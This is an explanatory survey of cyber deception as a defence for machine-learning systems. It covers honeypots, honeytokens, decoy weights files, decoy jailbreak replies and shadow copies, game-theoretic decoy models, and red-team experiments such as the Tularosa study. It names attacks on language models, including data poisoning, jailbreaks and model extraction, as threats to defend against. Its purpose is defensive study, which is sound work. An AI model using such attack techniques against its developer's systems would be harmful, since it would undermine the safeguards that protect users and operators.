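# Cyber deception as a defence for AI and machine-learning systems, and how it differs from conventional cyber security

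## What cyber deception is and what it can protect in a machine-learning system

Cyber deception defends computer systems by misleading attackers. The defender plants fake files, passwords or whole machines, disguises real ones, or sends misleading replies, so that the attacker sets off an alarm, loses time or goes after the wrong thing. Network defenders have used deception since the 1980s. Its use to defend machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, is more recent, and much of this work still reuses older techniques.

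A widely accepted definition of computer security deception comes from *Deception for Computer Security Defense* (Yuill, Feer and colleagues, 2004), which adapted it from the American military's definition of deception. It means deliberately misleading hackers to cause them "to take (or not take) specific actions that aid computer security". The resulting action matters because a trick that merely fools an attacker may do harm. For example, a clever decoy can draw a crowd of unskilled attackers whom the defender did not want. Hiding a machine's log files may leave an intruder so unsure what traces remain that they wipe the entire file system to be safe. The planner therefore starts from the action the attacker should take and works back to the belief that would produce it. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) adapts the definition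 and adds confusion as a goal. An attacker who cannot tell which of two password lists is real holds no false belief but may well hesitate.

A 2024 paper on cyber deception for AI systems, published by SPIE, the optics and photonics society, argues for treating deception as a category of its own. It objects that people use "cyber security" as a blanket term for all defences, which leaves out more offensive methods such as cyber deception.

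Machine-learning researchers also use the word "deception" for the reverse situation, in which an attacker fools the model. DARPA, the American military's research agency, used it this way in the name of its programme *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD). The programme dealt with inputs that have changes too slight for a person to notice but that make a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, give a different answer. DARPA (2021) gave the disruption of a self-driving vehicle as one possible result of attacks on such systems. GARD's researchers set out to build models that withstand these attacks. This is hardening, which removes or reduces weaknesses in the system itself and does not require deceiving the attacker.

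### Hiding the real and showing the false

The usual classification of deception techniques comes from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied deception in war, magic and nature. They divided it into hiding the real and showing the false, with three techniques under each. Almeshekah and Spafford present each set in order, with the deceiver moving to the next technique when the previous one proves too hard.

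The strongest form of hiding is masking, where the attacker never detects the real thing. The next best is repackaging, which makes it look like something else. The survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) gives the shuffling or encryption of personal data as an example of masking, and address hopping as an example of repackaging. In address hopping, machines keep changing their network addresses so that an eavesdropper cannot follow them. Dazzling is the weakest form, because the attacker knows the target is there but has to pick it out from a crowd of lookalikes. Almeshekah and Spafford describe a browser add-on, BogusBiter, that fits this pattern. When a user ignores a warning and types a password into a fraudulent site, the add-on sends a batch of invented logins along with the real one, so the thief doesn't know which is real.

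Showing can be done by mimicking, inventing or decoying. Mimicking imitates something that exists, for example with a fake copy of a company's web site. Inventing creates something with no original, such as a memo about a project nobody is running. Decoying draws attention away from the valuable parts of a system towards less valuable ones. Writers differ on how to distinguish inventing from decoying. In their 2026 position paper *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, Pappa and Williams treat inventions as static and decoys as responsive to the attacker. In one of their scenarios, a fictional engineer blogs about a sensitive project and an AI agent that supposedly helps with it. An intruder who searches the company's network for those names lands on a login page set up to raise the alarm. Their evidence that this works is anecdotal and comes from their own operations.

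Much of ordinary computer security is hiding, so it matters whether hiding counts as deception when the defender shows nothing in its place. Almeshekah and Spafford take Bell and Whaley to mean that hiding and showing always work together, if only implicitly. But Bell and Whaley write in their book *Cheating* that showing always involves hiding, while hiding almost never involves showing. Yuill and colleagues, in a report Bell co-wrote, settle the question by asking whether the defender means to misrepresent anything. Closed curtains on an empty house merely conceal the inside, which they call denial. The same curtains become deceptive if a fugitive lives there and wants the police to see an unremarkable home. By that test, encrypting a file is denial, even though the 2020 survey lists encryption among deceptive techniques. Naming the encrypted file as if it were an old holiday rota would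 make it deception.

### Aims and basic devices

Yuill and colleagues say deception can serve every standard purpose of a defence, from prevention to deterrence. Defenders build most of their deceptive devices only to detect intruders, delay them, divert them from the real target and study their methods.

The most familiar deception technique is the honeypot, a decoy system or service that has no legitimate use and records whoever interacts with it. For example, an office network might include a server named "payroll-backup" that contains no payroll data. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (Liebowitz, Nepal and colleagues, 2022) points out that an administrator might connect to such a machine by mistake during maintenance, but a connection is far more likely to come from an intruder or a data thief. A honeypot therefore raises few alarms, and they are worth investigating. The paper contrasts this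 with the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. Target's security system raised alarms at the first break-in, but reportedly nobody investigated them. The intruders spent about a month on the network and took 40 million card numbers.

How much a defender learns from a honeypot depends on how much it lets the attacker do. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) distinguishes low-interaction honeypots, which can reliably detect a scan or a simple request, from high-interaction ones, which let the attacker take over a full operating system while researchers watch. A medium-interaction honeypot offers services the attacker can interact with, but not an operating system.

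A honeytoken applies the same idea to a piece of data. One example is a fake password in a file of office notes. Nobody needs it for work, so the first attempt to log in with it shows that someone has been reading the file. Practitioners also call a fake login or key like this a canary credential. Yuill and colleagues built a similar tool, the honeyfile, a bait document with a name like passwords.txt that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it. Fake data can also reveal a theft long after it happens. Liebowitz and colleagues describe a commercial product that plants fake documents, card numbers and email addresses, then searches social media and criminal marketplaces for them.

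Some fakes mainly waste the attacker's time. *Improving Security Using Deception* (Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah, 2013) describes "endless files", which look small on the server but use up the thief's bandwidth during the download. Rowe's *Deception in defense of computer systems from cyber-attack* notes that ordinary systems can also deceive attackers without a separate decoy, by using false delays and false error messages.

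A defender can divert suspected attackers to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the real service. An online shop, for example, might quietly move a suspicious visitor to a duplicate site with made-up customers in its database. *Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (2017) describes the underlying arrangement, in which an intrusion detector inspects incoming traffic and forwards whatever looks malicious to a honeypot, so that the attack doesn't reach the real system. A shadow copy is of no use until the detector has spotted an attacker, whereas a honeypot can identify attackers by waiting for them to touch it. If the detector misjudges a genuine customer, that customer is sent to the duplicate site too.

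These devices began as improvisations. In August 1986 an intruder broke into the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after its computers, let him stay in order to trace him. According to Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, the man never stayed connected long enough for technicians to find his telephone line. So the staff wrote bogus memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and put alarms on them. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, and the technicians finished the trace. A few months later, a letter asking for classified information arrived for a secretary who existed only in the memos. The intruder was Markus Hess, a West German who sold what he found to the KGB. A decade later Cohen (1998), in *The Deception ToolKit*, announced free software that made a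 computer appear to have many well-known security holes. An attacker who tried one might take a fake password file and waste hours cracking it, according to the project's page, *Deception Toolkit*. Cohen also claimed network port 365 for machines to announce that they were running deceptions, hoping that the announcement alone would eventually deter attackers. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation that studies attackers' tools, tactics and motives, dates from 1999, according to its *About Us* page.

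### A company that serves a language model

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it through an interface where customers send text and receive the model's answers. The company and the decoys described below are imaginary, but they show how exposure differs between the parts of such a system.

Cyber deception can help protect a model's training data. An attacker who slips doctored examples into the data can teach the model a falsehood or a hidden habit, which is called poisoning. A company might set up a decoy folder that looks like a collection point for new training text but that no training run ever reads. If an attacker adds examples to the folder, the company can see what they wanted the model to learn, and the model is unaffected.

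The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. To detect theft, the company could place a decoy beside the real file, with a plausible name and size and an alarm on it. Liebowitz and colleagues had to decide how realistic a decoy should be when they generated fake software repositories as bait, using a system trained on 3,254 public ones. They settled for code that looks right in a search result or on a brief inspection, and did not require it to compile. A fake weights file could pass a similar inspection. It would fail as soon as the thief loaded and queried it, but the alarm would already have gone off.

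The machines that run the model for customers face ordinary intrusion, so an ordinary honeypot suits them. This is an extra server in the list, with a name like its neighbours' and no customer traffic. Once inside, an intruder will often look for credentials. Stoll's intruder searched files and email for passwords that users had left in plain text, and so found the means to enter a Cray supercomputer. A fake access key in a configuration file is a honeytoken meant for intruders who search for credentials in this way.

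The model's answers are harder to protect, because the attacker doesn't need to break in and may be a paying customer. One customer may attack the filter that screens requests, using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The company could train a trapdoor into the filter, a deliberate weakness that such attacks drift towards, so that it can recognise them. Another customer may collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. This is called model extraction, or distillation when the copied model is a language model, and the company could give the suspected copier subtly wrong answers. A third customer may try a jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets the model to produce output its developer has forbidden. The company could return a decoy reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing usable. It could also move any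 of these accounts to a shadow copy of the whole service.

False answers can reach legitimate customers, a risk that other decoys mostly avoid. A fake weights file sits where no customer goes, but false answers go through the same channel as true ones, so a company that mistakes a customer for an attacker will mislead someone who paid for true answers. The false answers also have to remain convincing when attackers see them repeatedly. Almeshekah and Spafford distinguish systems that always respond truthfully from those that deceive naively and those that deceive intelligently. Their example of naive deception is a machine that gives every unauthorised caller the same fake network port. Once attackers know the number, receiving it only alerts them to the deception. A language model that answered every jailbreak with the same fake recipe would also be deceiving naively. An intelligent deception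 looks like normal service even to someone who has dealt with the system before.

### Why deception leans towards offence

Yuill and colleagues call deception an "offensive security-measure", though their report does not cover hacking the hackers. Deception is offensive in that it attacks the intruder's decision-making. An intruder who has just arrived on a network knows little beyond what its data shows, and the defender controls that data, so the defender can feed the intruder falsehoods while acting only on the defender's own machines. Almeshekah and Spafford similarly argue that the assumption that hacking back is ethically wrong helps to keep defenders at a disadvantage, although deceiving an attacker is different from attacking one.

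Deception is one of a range of protective measures. Almeshekah and colleagues order them from denial and isolation, through obfuscation and then deception, to attribution and counter-operations. *Into the Gray Zone*, a 2016 George Washington University report on what private companies may do against hackers, uses a finer scale. It puts firewalls and patches at the passive end, honeypots and deception among the low-risk active measures, and hacking back beyond the active end.

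The imaginary company could protect its weights with measures from across the whole range. Encrypting the weights only conceals them, storing them under a dull name misrepresents them, and placing a fake file beside them adds a decoy. None of these measures touches anyone else's computer. The company could also hide a beacon, a piece of code that sends a signal, in the fake file. *Into the Gray Zone* distinguishes beacons that alert the owner when someone tries to take a file off the network from beacons that, once outside, report back on the computers the file passes through. It ranks the second kind as riskier because it collects information from other people's machines. A fake file that damages the thief's computer would go further. It would be a counterattack, a defensive measure that causes effects on the attacker's own machines or agents. A counterattack is commonly called hacking back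 when the defender acts on computers it does not own.

The line between deception and retaliation is not always clear in practice. The endless file sits on the defender's server and the thief chooses to download it, but it clogs the thief's connection. Almeshekah and colleagues still class it as deception, and they add that carefully designed false information could even damage an adversary's servers. In 1999 the hosting company Conxion traced a flood of hostile traffic against the World Trade Organization's servers and sent it back to its source. This was clearly retaliation rather than deception, because it did not depend on anyone believing anything false. *Into the Gray Zone* argues that private firms should have authority to retaliate in this way only in limited circumstances, in cooperation with a government or under powers it delegates. The law also limits such retaliation.

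## How deception differs from perimeter defence and hardening: the theory

The imaginary company would already have firewalls, logins and patched servers before it planted any decoys. Firewalls and logins are part of perimeter defence, which controls who and what may enter a system. The filter that screens customers' prompts does the same job for the model. Patching servers and training a model to resist attack are both forms of hardening. Perimeter defence and hardening aim to make an attack fail, whereas deception lets part of the attack succeed, or seem to, against something that doesn't matter.

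| | Perimeter defence | Hardening | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | Requests, logins and traffic at the boundary | Weaknesses in the system or model | The attacker's beliefs and choices |
| When it works | Before entry | When an attack reaches a weakness that the defender has already fixed | While the attacker explores, and sometimes after data has left |
| How it fails | A stolen login or an unfamiliar attack gets through | The attacker finds a weakness the defender missed | The attacker spots the fake, never meets it or doesn't care |
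| What it tells the defender | Which requests it blocked, many of them harmless | Little, since a failed attack may leave no trace | That someone is there, what they want and how they work |
| What it costs honest users | Extra logins, delays and wrongful blocks | Downtime, lost features, sometimes a less useful model | Almost nothing if the decoy is out of their way, but false answers if the defender misjudges them |

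The main argument for combining the three is that they fail in different circumstances. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, note that access controls and intrusion detection do badly against attackers who subvert the controls or use new attacks. A login page can't distinguish someone with a stolen password from the password's owner. A decoy can detect an intruder without recognising the attack, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy. *PHANTOM* (2026), which presents a generator of fake credentials, points out that a stolen honeytoken can still raise the alarm when the thief uses it, even if nobody noticed the break-in.

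However, decoys do not fix the underlying weakness. An intruder who already knows where a model's weights are stored can avoid every honeypot on the network, and only encryption or a well-guarded login will stop them.

Beltrán López, Gil Pérez and Nespoli (2024), in *Cyber Deception*, call deception cost-effective because decoys are often cheaper than protecting every asset against every possible threat. The comparison is uneven, because decoys don't protect every asset either. The same survey cites an earlier review that attributed the slow adoption of deception to the expense of making realistic fakes. Zhu and colleagues suggest how both can be true: honeyfiles and honeytokens are simple to deploy, but elaborate honeypots are costly, and attackers learn to spot decoys that the defender doesn't keep reconfiguring. They add that honest users may need extra procedures so that the fakes don't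 confuse them. Only experiments that measure harm to the real target can show whether decoys are worth more than the same effort spent on hardening.

### Decoys inside zero trust

A perimeter is hard to defend when staff work from home and the company's data sits on rented servers. Zero trust drops the assumption that anything inside the perimeter is safe. The system verifies every request, wherever it comes from, and gives each user only the access they need. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST, describes the aim as secure, authorised access from any place, at any time and on any device. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024) lists "presume breach" and "never trust, always verify" among its tenets.

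A defender who presumes a breach needs a way to find the intruder, and verification alone may not provide one. If an intruder takes over an engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in, requests for files the engineer may open will pass many of the checks. A decoy exposes the intruder if they choose to open it. Booz Allen's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Through Cyber Deception*, a consultancy's pitch for combining zero trust with deception, proposes placing fake accounts in the company's user directory and on staff machines, so that any use of them alerts the security team.

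Access rules can also contain decoys. *An Insider Threat Mitigation Framework Using Attribute Based Access Control* (2023) cites work by Kaghazgaran and colleagues, who added "honey permissions" and "honey objects" to role-based access control, in which a person's job determines what they may open. They wanted to catch insiders, whom a perimeter can't keep out. At the imaginary company, an engineer's role might include permission to open a folder called "weights-archive" that no task requires. The system would grant the request and raise an alarm.

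Zero trust makes decoys harder to place. An intruder with narrow access sees little of the network, so a honeypot on a segment they can't reach is useless. The company would need a few decoys within reach of each role.

### The threats to a model and the two kinds of answer

Machine learning adds targets that an ordinary network doesn't have. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) traces attacks through the whole process, from collecting raw data to retraining. Much of the research it reviews deals with poisoning, evasion (which includes adversarial examples) and model stealing. The table shows how both kinds of defence address these threats and the others the imaginary company faces.

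| Threat | Perimeter defence or hardening | Deception | What sets the deception off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Limit who can add data; screen new examples | Decoy collection folder that no training run reads | Someone adds a file |
| Theft of the weights | Encrypt the file; restrict access and outgoing transfers | Fake weights file | Someone opens or copies it |
| Intrusion into the serving machines | Firewalls, patches, stronger logins | Honeypot server; fake access key | Someone connects or logs in |
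| Adversarial examples against the request filter | Train the filter on such examples | Trapdoor in the filter | An input matches the trapdoor's known pattern |
| Model extraction | Limit queries; check customers' identities | Subtly wrong answers | The company judges that a customer is copying |
| Jailbreak | Safety training; filters on prompts and answers | Decoy reply, or transfer to a shadow copy | The company judges that a prompt is a jailbreak |

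The last column shows which deceptions need a separate detector. Decoy files, keys and servers work without one, while false answers and shadow copies rely on one and are affected by every mistake it makes. The trapdoor falls in between, because the attack itself produces the telltale pattern but the company has to check every input for it, including honest ones.

### Why false alarms matter more than missed attacks

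Honest users vastly outnumber attackers, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose the company receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. That gives 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alerts are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a day's alerts would take about 168 hours.

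Now suppose the company plants a honeytoken, a fake access key stored where no legitimate program looks. Five of the 10 attackers find and try it, and so does one honest client who stumbles on it. Five of the six alerts are real, a precision of 83%, and someone can check all six in an hour. To match that precision while still catching 9 attackers, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.0002%.

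Statisticians call the underlying mistake the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a test by its accuracy and ignore the rarity of what it tests for. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the idea to computer security in 2000. His example is a small installation that generates 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. If a detector missed nothing and had a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Lowering the detection rate has much less effect. With the false alarm rate at one in 100,000, a drop in detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

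Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he used studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. Those suggested that most people no longer trust an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Xiong and colleagues describe attacks that make a machine-learning intrusion detector flag so much legitimate traffic that staff ignore its alerts or the service stops working.

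The honeytoken's advantage depends on the assumption that honest users have no reason to touch it. A backup program that opens every file, or a customer's software that tries every key it finds, would break that assumption. With 100 honest touches instead of one, the precision falls from 83% to under 5%. With about 555, it is no better than the detector's. Much of the skill in using honeytokens is therefore in putting them where honest users and their software are unlikely to touch them.

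The honeytoken also missed half the attackers, while the detector missed one in ten. There is good reason to keep both, because if they miss attackers for unrelated reasons, only one attacker in twenty escapes both. The honeytoken can also help staff decide which of the detector's thousand alerts to read first.

By the same arithmetic, if the company sent a decoy reply to every request its detector flagged, it would give false answers to about 1,000 honest requests and only 9 malicious ones. It would do better to send false answers only to accounts that had already touched a honeytoken, which in the example belong to five attackers and one honest client.

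### How many decoys it takes

Decoys can also protect real assets by drawing attacks away from them. Suppose an attacker picks one target from a network with r real assets and d decoys, and let a be the attractiveness of a decoy relative to a real asset. An a of 1 means the attacker is equally likely to pick either, and an a of 2 means a decoy is twice as likely a choice. The share of attacks that land on decoys, q, is then

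q = ad / (ad + r)

With ten real servers and five decoys that are just as attractive to attackers, a third of attacks hit decoys. If each decoy is twice as attractive as a real server, half do. If attackers can recognise every decoy, the decoys' attractiveness, a, is zero and adding more will not help.

Realism therefore matters as much as quantity. According to *PHANTOM*, fake credentials made from templates are recognisable because they don't fit the organisation. A real key at a payments firm would carry a role name matching the firm's own services, while a template might just use "admin". Across three simulated scanners, 13% of the tokens made by the paper's system would be flagged as fake, against 39.1% of template-based ones. If an attacker found ten fakes among ten real keys, discarded whatever the scanner flagged and chose at random from the rest, then by the formula about 47% of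 attempts would use fakes in the first case and 38% in the second. Human attackers may do better or worse than those scanners.

*Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* treats honeypots as a scarce resource and analyses how best to use them. In its basic game, the honeypot selection game, real machines differ in importance and the defender chooses how valuable each honeypot should look. A sensible defender varies how valuable the honeypots look, because if all of them resembled the most valuable machine on the network, an attacker who expected this would distrust any machine that looked so valuable. In an extension of the game, the attacker can probe machines before choosing one, but the probes sometimes give the wrong answer.

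Decoys can also deter attackers altogether, if the attacker knows roughly how common they are. Let V be the attacker's gain from reaching a real target and C the loss from touching a decoy, which might mean wasted work, exposed tools or a closed account. An attack hits a real target with probability 1 − q and a decoy with probability q, so its expected value is

(1 − q)V − qC

This is positive when q is below V/(V + C). With V = 10 and C = 5, the limit is 2/3, so a rational attacker stays away if more than two-thirds of attacks would land on decoys.

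Combining the two formulas shows that the limit is reached when ad/r equals V/C. Protecting ten real servers therefore takes 20 equally attractive decoys when C is 5, 100 when C is 1, and 1,000 when C is 0.1. As C approaches zero, the limit approaches 1, and deterrence requires nearly everything on the network to be fake.

A cheap automated attacker fits that description. Li (2026), in *When AI Meets AI*, argues that language models lower the cost of attacks and that fixed decoys adapt poorly to attackers who learn as they explore. The paper proposes a defence and has no results yet, but its point about cost bears directly on C. An AI attacker that spends an afternoon in a honeypot wastes only some of its operator's computing time. Even a ban does the operator little harm if opening a new account takes minutes.

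Detection still works, because the alarm goes off whether or not the attacker minds. An attacker with nothing to lose may be easier to catch, since it has no reason to be careful. If a third of attempts land on decoys, an intruder who tries five machines at random has an 87% chance of touching at least one decoy. The defender can also raise C again by acting on the alarm. Revoking a stolen login that took weeks to get sets an attacker back more than any time lost in the honeypot.

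### Playing against an attacker who reasons

The deterrence model takes the attacker's beliefs as given and lets the defender move only once, by choosing the number of decoys. In game theory, each side can anticipate the other. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) reviews 24 papers that model defensive deception this way. Several of the papers on honeypots use a signalling game, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't (the sender's type) and sends a message that may be false. The receiver updates their beliefs and then acts. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the receiver's beliefs fit the sender's behaviour.

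Carroll and Grosu (2011), in *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security*, made the defender the sender. The type is whether a machine is real or a honeypot, and the message is how it looks. The defender may disguise a honeypot as a normal machine or a normal machine as a honeypot. Pawlick and colleagues explain that this game has no separating equilibrium, in which appearance would reveal a machine's type, because the defender never wants to reveal it completely. In some equilibria all machines look alike, while in others the defender does best by revealing the type in part. The absence of a separating equilibrium depends on disguises carrying no penalty. When Çeker and colleagues included a penalty for disguise in the defender's payoff, equilibria appeared in which machines look like what they are.

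Disguising a real machine as a honeypot makes real machines less attractive to attackers, which, by the dilution formula, has the same effect as making decoys more attractive. *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots* examines when an attacker who suspects a honeypot should give up. In its experiments, people could notice fairly subtle signs of deception in otherwise normal text. This makes real honeypots harder to conceal, but it helps fake ones because attackers are more likely to notice the planted clues. An attacker who thinks they have outsmarted the defender may also be less alert to a subtler trick. However, an attacker whose C is close to zero has little reason to leave.

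*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds the same threshold as the simple model in a more elaborate game about defending systems such as power grids and factories. In this game, the attacker sees how busy each machine looks. A real machine's work determines how busy it looks, but the defender can spend resources to make a honeypot look busy. When every real machine looks busy, the attacker attacks everything as long as the proportion of honeypots is below V/(V + C).

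Above that proportion, attacks on busy-looking machines fall but don't stop. If nobody attacked, the defender would have no reason to make honeypots look busy. Every busy-looking machine would then be real, and attacking them would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a fraction of busy-looking machines equal to the cost of making a honeypot look busy divided by the defender's gain when someone attacks it. If looking busy costs 1 and an attack yields information worth 10, the attacker attacks one busy-looking machine in ten.

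Xu and colleagues also find that, for some values of the costs and gains, the defender does best by keeping the proportion of honeypots just below the threshold at which attackers hold back, because a honeypot benefits the defender when someone attacks it. Deterring attackers and learning from them are therefore competing aims, and a company that wants to study how people steal weights would choose a different proportion from one that only wants to deter attacks.

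All of this assumes that attackers can't tell a decoy by inspecting it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) drops this assumption by adding a detector that sometimes alerts the attacker to a deception. The ability to detect honeypots always helps the attacker, but in some cases it also helps the defender, so a perfect disguise isn't always worth the effort.

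These results apply to rational players who know the costs, the gains and the proportion of decoys. Real attackers know little of this and may misjudge it. Zhu and colleagues list the difficulty of learning an attacker's motives among the main obstacles to choosing a good deception. Researchers have tested whether merely telling human intruders about decoys changes what they do.

### Is deception just security through obscurity?

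Security engineers distrust "security through obscurity", meaning any defence that works only while the attacker doesn't know about it. Cryptographers instead follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A fake weights file seems to violate this principle, because it fools only a thief who thinks it is real.

The company can publish its method and keep secret only which items are fake, and that secret then works like a cryptographic key. Game theorists often assume that the attacker knows the method. In a Stackelberg game, for example, the defender moves first and the attacker responds after seeing the defender's strategy. Pawlick and colleagues describe one such game, by Durkota and colleagues, in which the attacker knows how many honeypots are on the network but not which machines they are. Even so, the honeypots are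 useful. Publicity may even help, because deterrence depends on attackers believing that decoys are common.

As a key, though, it is very short. With seven decoys beside one real weights file, a thief who picks at random has a one in eight chance of getting the real one first, whereas an encryption key has far too many possible values to guess. The decoys are more like the four-digit code on a bank card, which is easy to guess in principle but works because the machine keeps the card after a few wrong tries. They likewise protect the real file only if a wrong guess has consequences, such as setting off an alarm; otherwise they just slow the thief down.

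A random key also looks like any other, while a decoy can differ from the real thing in ways its maker didn't notice. An attacker who learns that template-made credentials all use the same role name can pick out every one. The objection is right about that kind of decoy, because the method itself was the secret. The company can guard against this by testing its fakes on someone who knows exactly how it made them. Machine-learning researchers have a similar standard in the white-box attack, which Xiong and colleagues define as one where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and weights. This is a hard test for a trapdoor, because its secret is inside the model, which the attacker can inspect.

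The reply is weakest for false answers. A customer who suspects the company feeds wrong answers to copiers can ask the same question from a second account and compare the answers, or check the answer against known facts. Keeping the method secret would only delay detection. A list of decoy files can also leak, but the company can then move and rename the files, much as it would change a stolen password.

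## Experiments with human intruders

Experiments with people show how attackers behave when they have to guess the odds, which the players in the game-theoretic models already know. In the most informative experiments, researchers hire red teamers, professionals who break into networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

### One team, four attempts

Researchers at the US National Security Agency sent the same three-person red team into a working research network four times, about six months apart. The team had to map the network and steal anything of interest while thinking aloud. Ferguson-Walter, LaFon and Shade (2017) drew on this pilot work in *Friend or Faux* to argue that deception makes attackers waste effort and reveal themselves. Ferguson-Walter (2022) describes each exercise in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception*.

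The first time, the team didn't know about the decoys, which were cheap and offered little interaction. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network but drew 83% of the exploits (attempts to break in through a software flaw). By the dilution formula, each decoy was about 21 times as attractive as a real machine. That is almost certainly too high, because the formula treats every attack as a new choice of target, while an attacker may retry an exploit that fails on a decoy. The team blamed the failures on mistyped commands or unreliable tools, not on fake machines. If they tried each decoy five times for every attempt on a real machine, the decoys were only about four times as attractive.

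Before the second attempt, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team grew more cautious and switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 ones, but there were decoys among both, and the team was no better at telling them from real machines. Before the third attempt, the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake and never worked out that all the machines were real.

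For the fourth attempt, the team had the decoy product's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to identify than they expected, but they now knew what triggered the alarm and avoided it. Keeping the list of decoys secret was therefore not enough to keep the alarm effective once the team knew the method. The decoys still restricted the team, who had to use older, slower methods and stop sending traffic across the network to avoid the alarm.

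Three people who learn from each attempt can't show how much of this was due to the decoys, and there was no comparison group.

### The Tularosa study

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of an experiment with over 130 professional red teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses a day's work by 123 of them. Each worked alone on an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be exploited. The researchers warned some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network and did not mention it to the rest.

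| Group | People | Successful exploits reported, average | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines, average | People who took valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

EternalBlue is an attack on Windows file sharing that was well known at the time, and the researchers had deliberately left some machines open to it. Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successful exploits and made fewer detectable EternalBlue attacks on real machines. The difference in stolen files just missed the usual threshold for significance, with p = 0.055, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 18.

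When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that named a particular machine named a decoy. Half the machines were decoys, so the dilution formula gives an attractiveness of about 1.1, which is far below the 21 from the pilot and means that these decoys worked mainly because there were many of them.

Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. This is a good result for detection, but it was easy to achieve because the most sensitive alert fired whenever any traffic reached a decoy, so a scan of the whole network would trigger it. The simulated network also lacked the careless users and misconfigurations of a real one, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the same alert would raise in an office.

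The main weakness of the comparison is that the decoys doubled the number of machines from 50 to 100, so participants may have made less progress simply because they had more to search. Ferguson-Walter explains that the researchers considered keeping the total at 50 by replacing 25 real machines with decoys. They decided against it because defenders normally add decoys to a network, and because adding them meant every participant would face the same real machines. This weakness hardly matters to a defender who wants to know whether adding decoys helps, but it does matter to one deciding whether to pay for convincing decoys, since 50 dull but genuine machines might have slowed the attackers just as much.

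### Can a warning make decoys work better?

The Tularosa study suggests that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. The warned and unwarned groups with decoys both faced 100 machines, so the number of machines can't explain the differences between them. In the most popular attack tool, warned participants selected an average of 3.4 decoys as targets, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants. The warned participants also set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes instead of 21. According to Ferguson-Walter, they misidentified 45% more machines, for example by taking a real one for a decoy. One warned participant correctly identified some decoys but also dismissed several real machines as fakes.

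Ferguson-Walter also reports that 53% of the participants with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 25% of those with both. Because the groups differed in both decoys and warning, these figures can't isolate the effect of the warning. The evidence is also weaker than the 2021 paper's p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the chi-square statistic printed beside it, 4.48, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03 for a comparison of two groups.

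Other results are ambiguous. Of the 30 unwarned participants with decoys, 22 tried to log in to one, compared with 11 of the 30 warned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as less progress by the warned group, but it could equally mean that the warning helped people avoid the decoys. The researchers count more minor alerts as a success because they aid detection, and fewer serious alerts as a success because they suggest slower progress. This makes it hard to say what result would have counted against deception. The researchers also tested many measures and left out the comparisons that were not significant, so some of the positive findings may be due to chance.

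A warning on its own had no statistically significant effect. Some participants who faced no decoys still blamed deception for their failures, and one complained of spending a day going down "rabbit holes". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for a false warning to be believable, whereas the pilot team had a working network with many real oddities to misinterpret.

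Taken with the pilot, this suggests that a defender can safely admit to using decoys but should not reveal which product they use or what triggers its alarm. People who got the vague warning went looking for decoys, while those who got the manual learned how to avoid setting off the alarm.

### False replies from real machines

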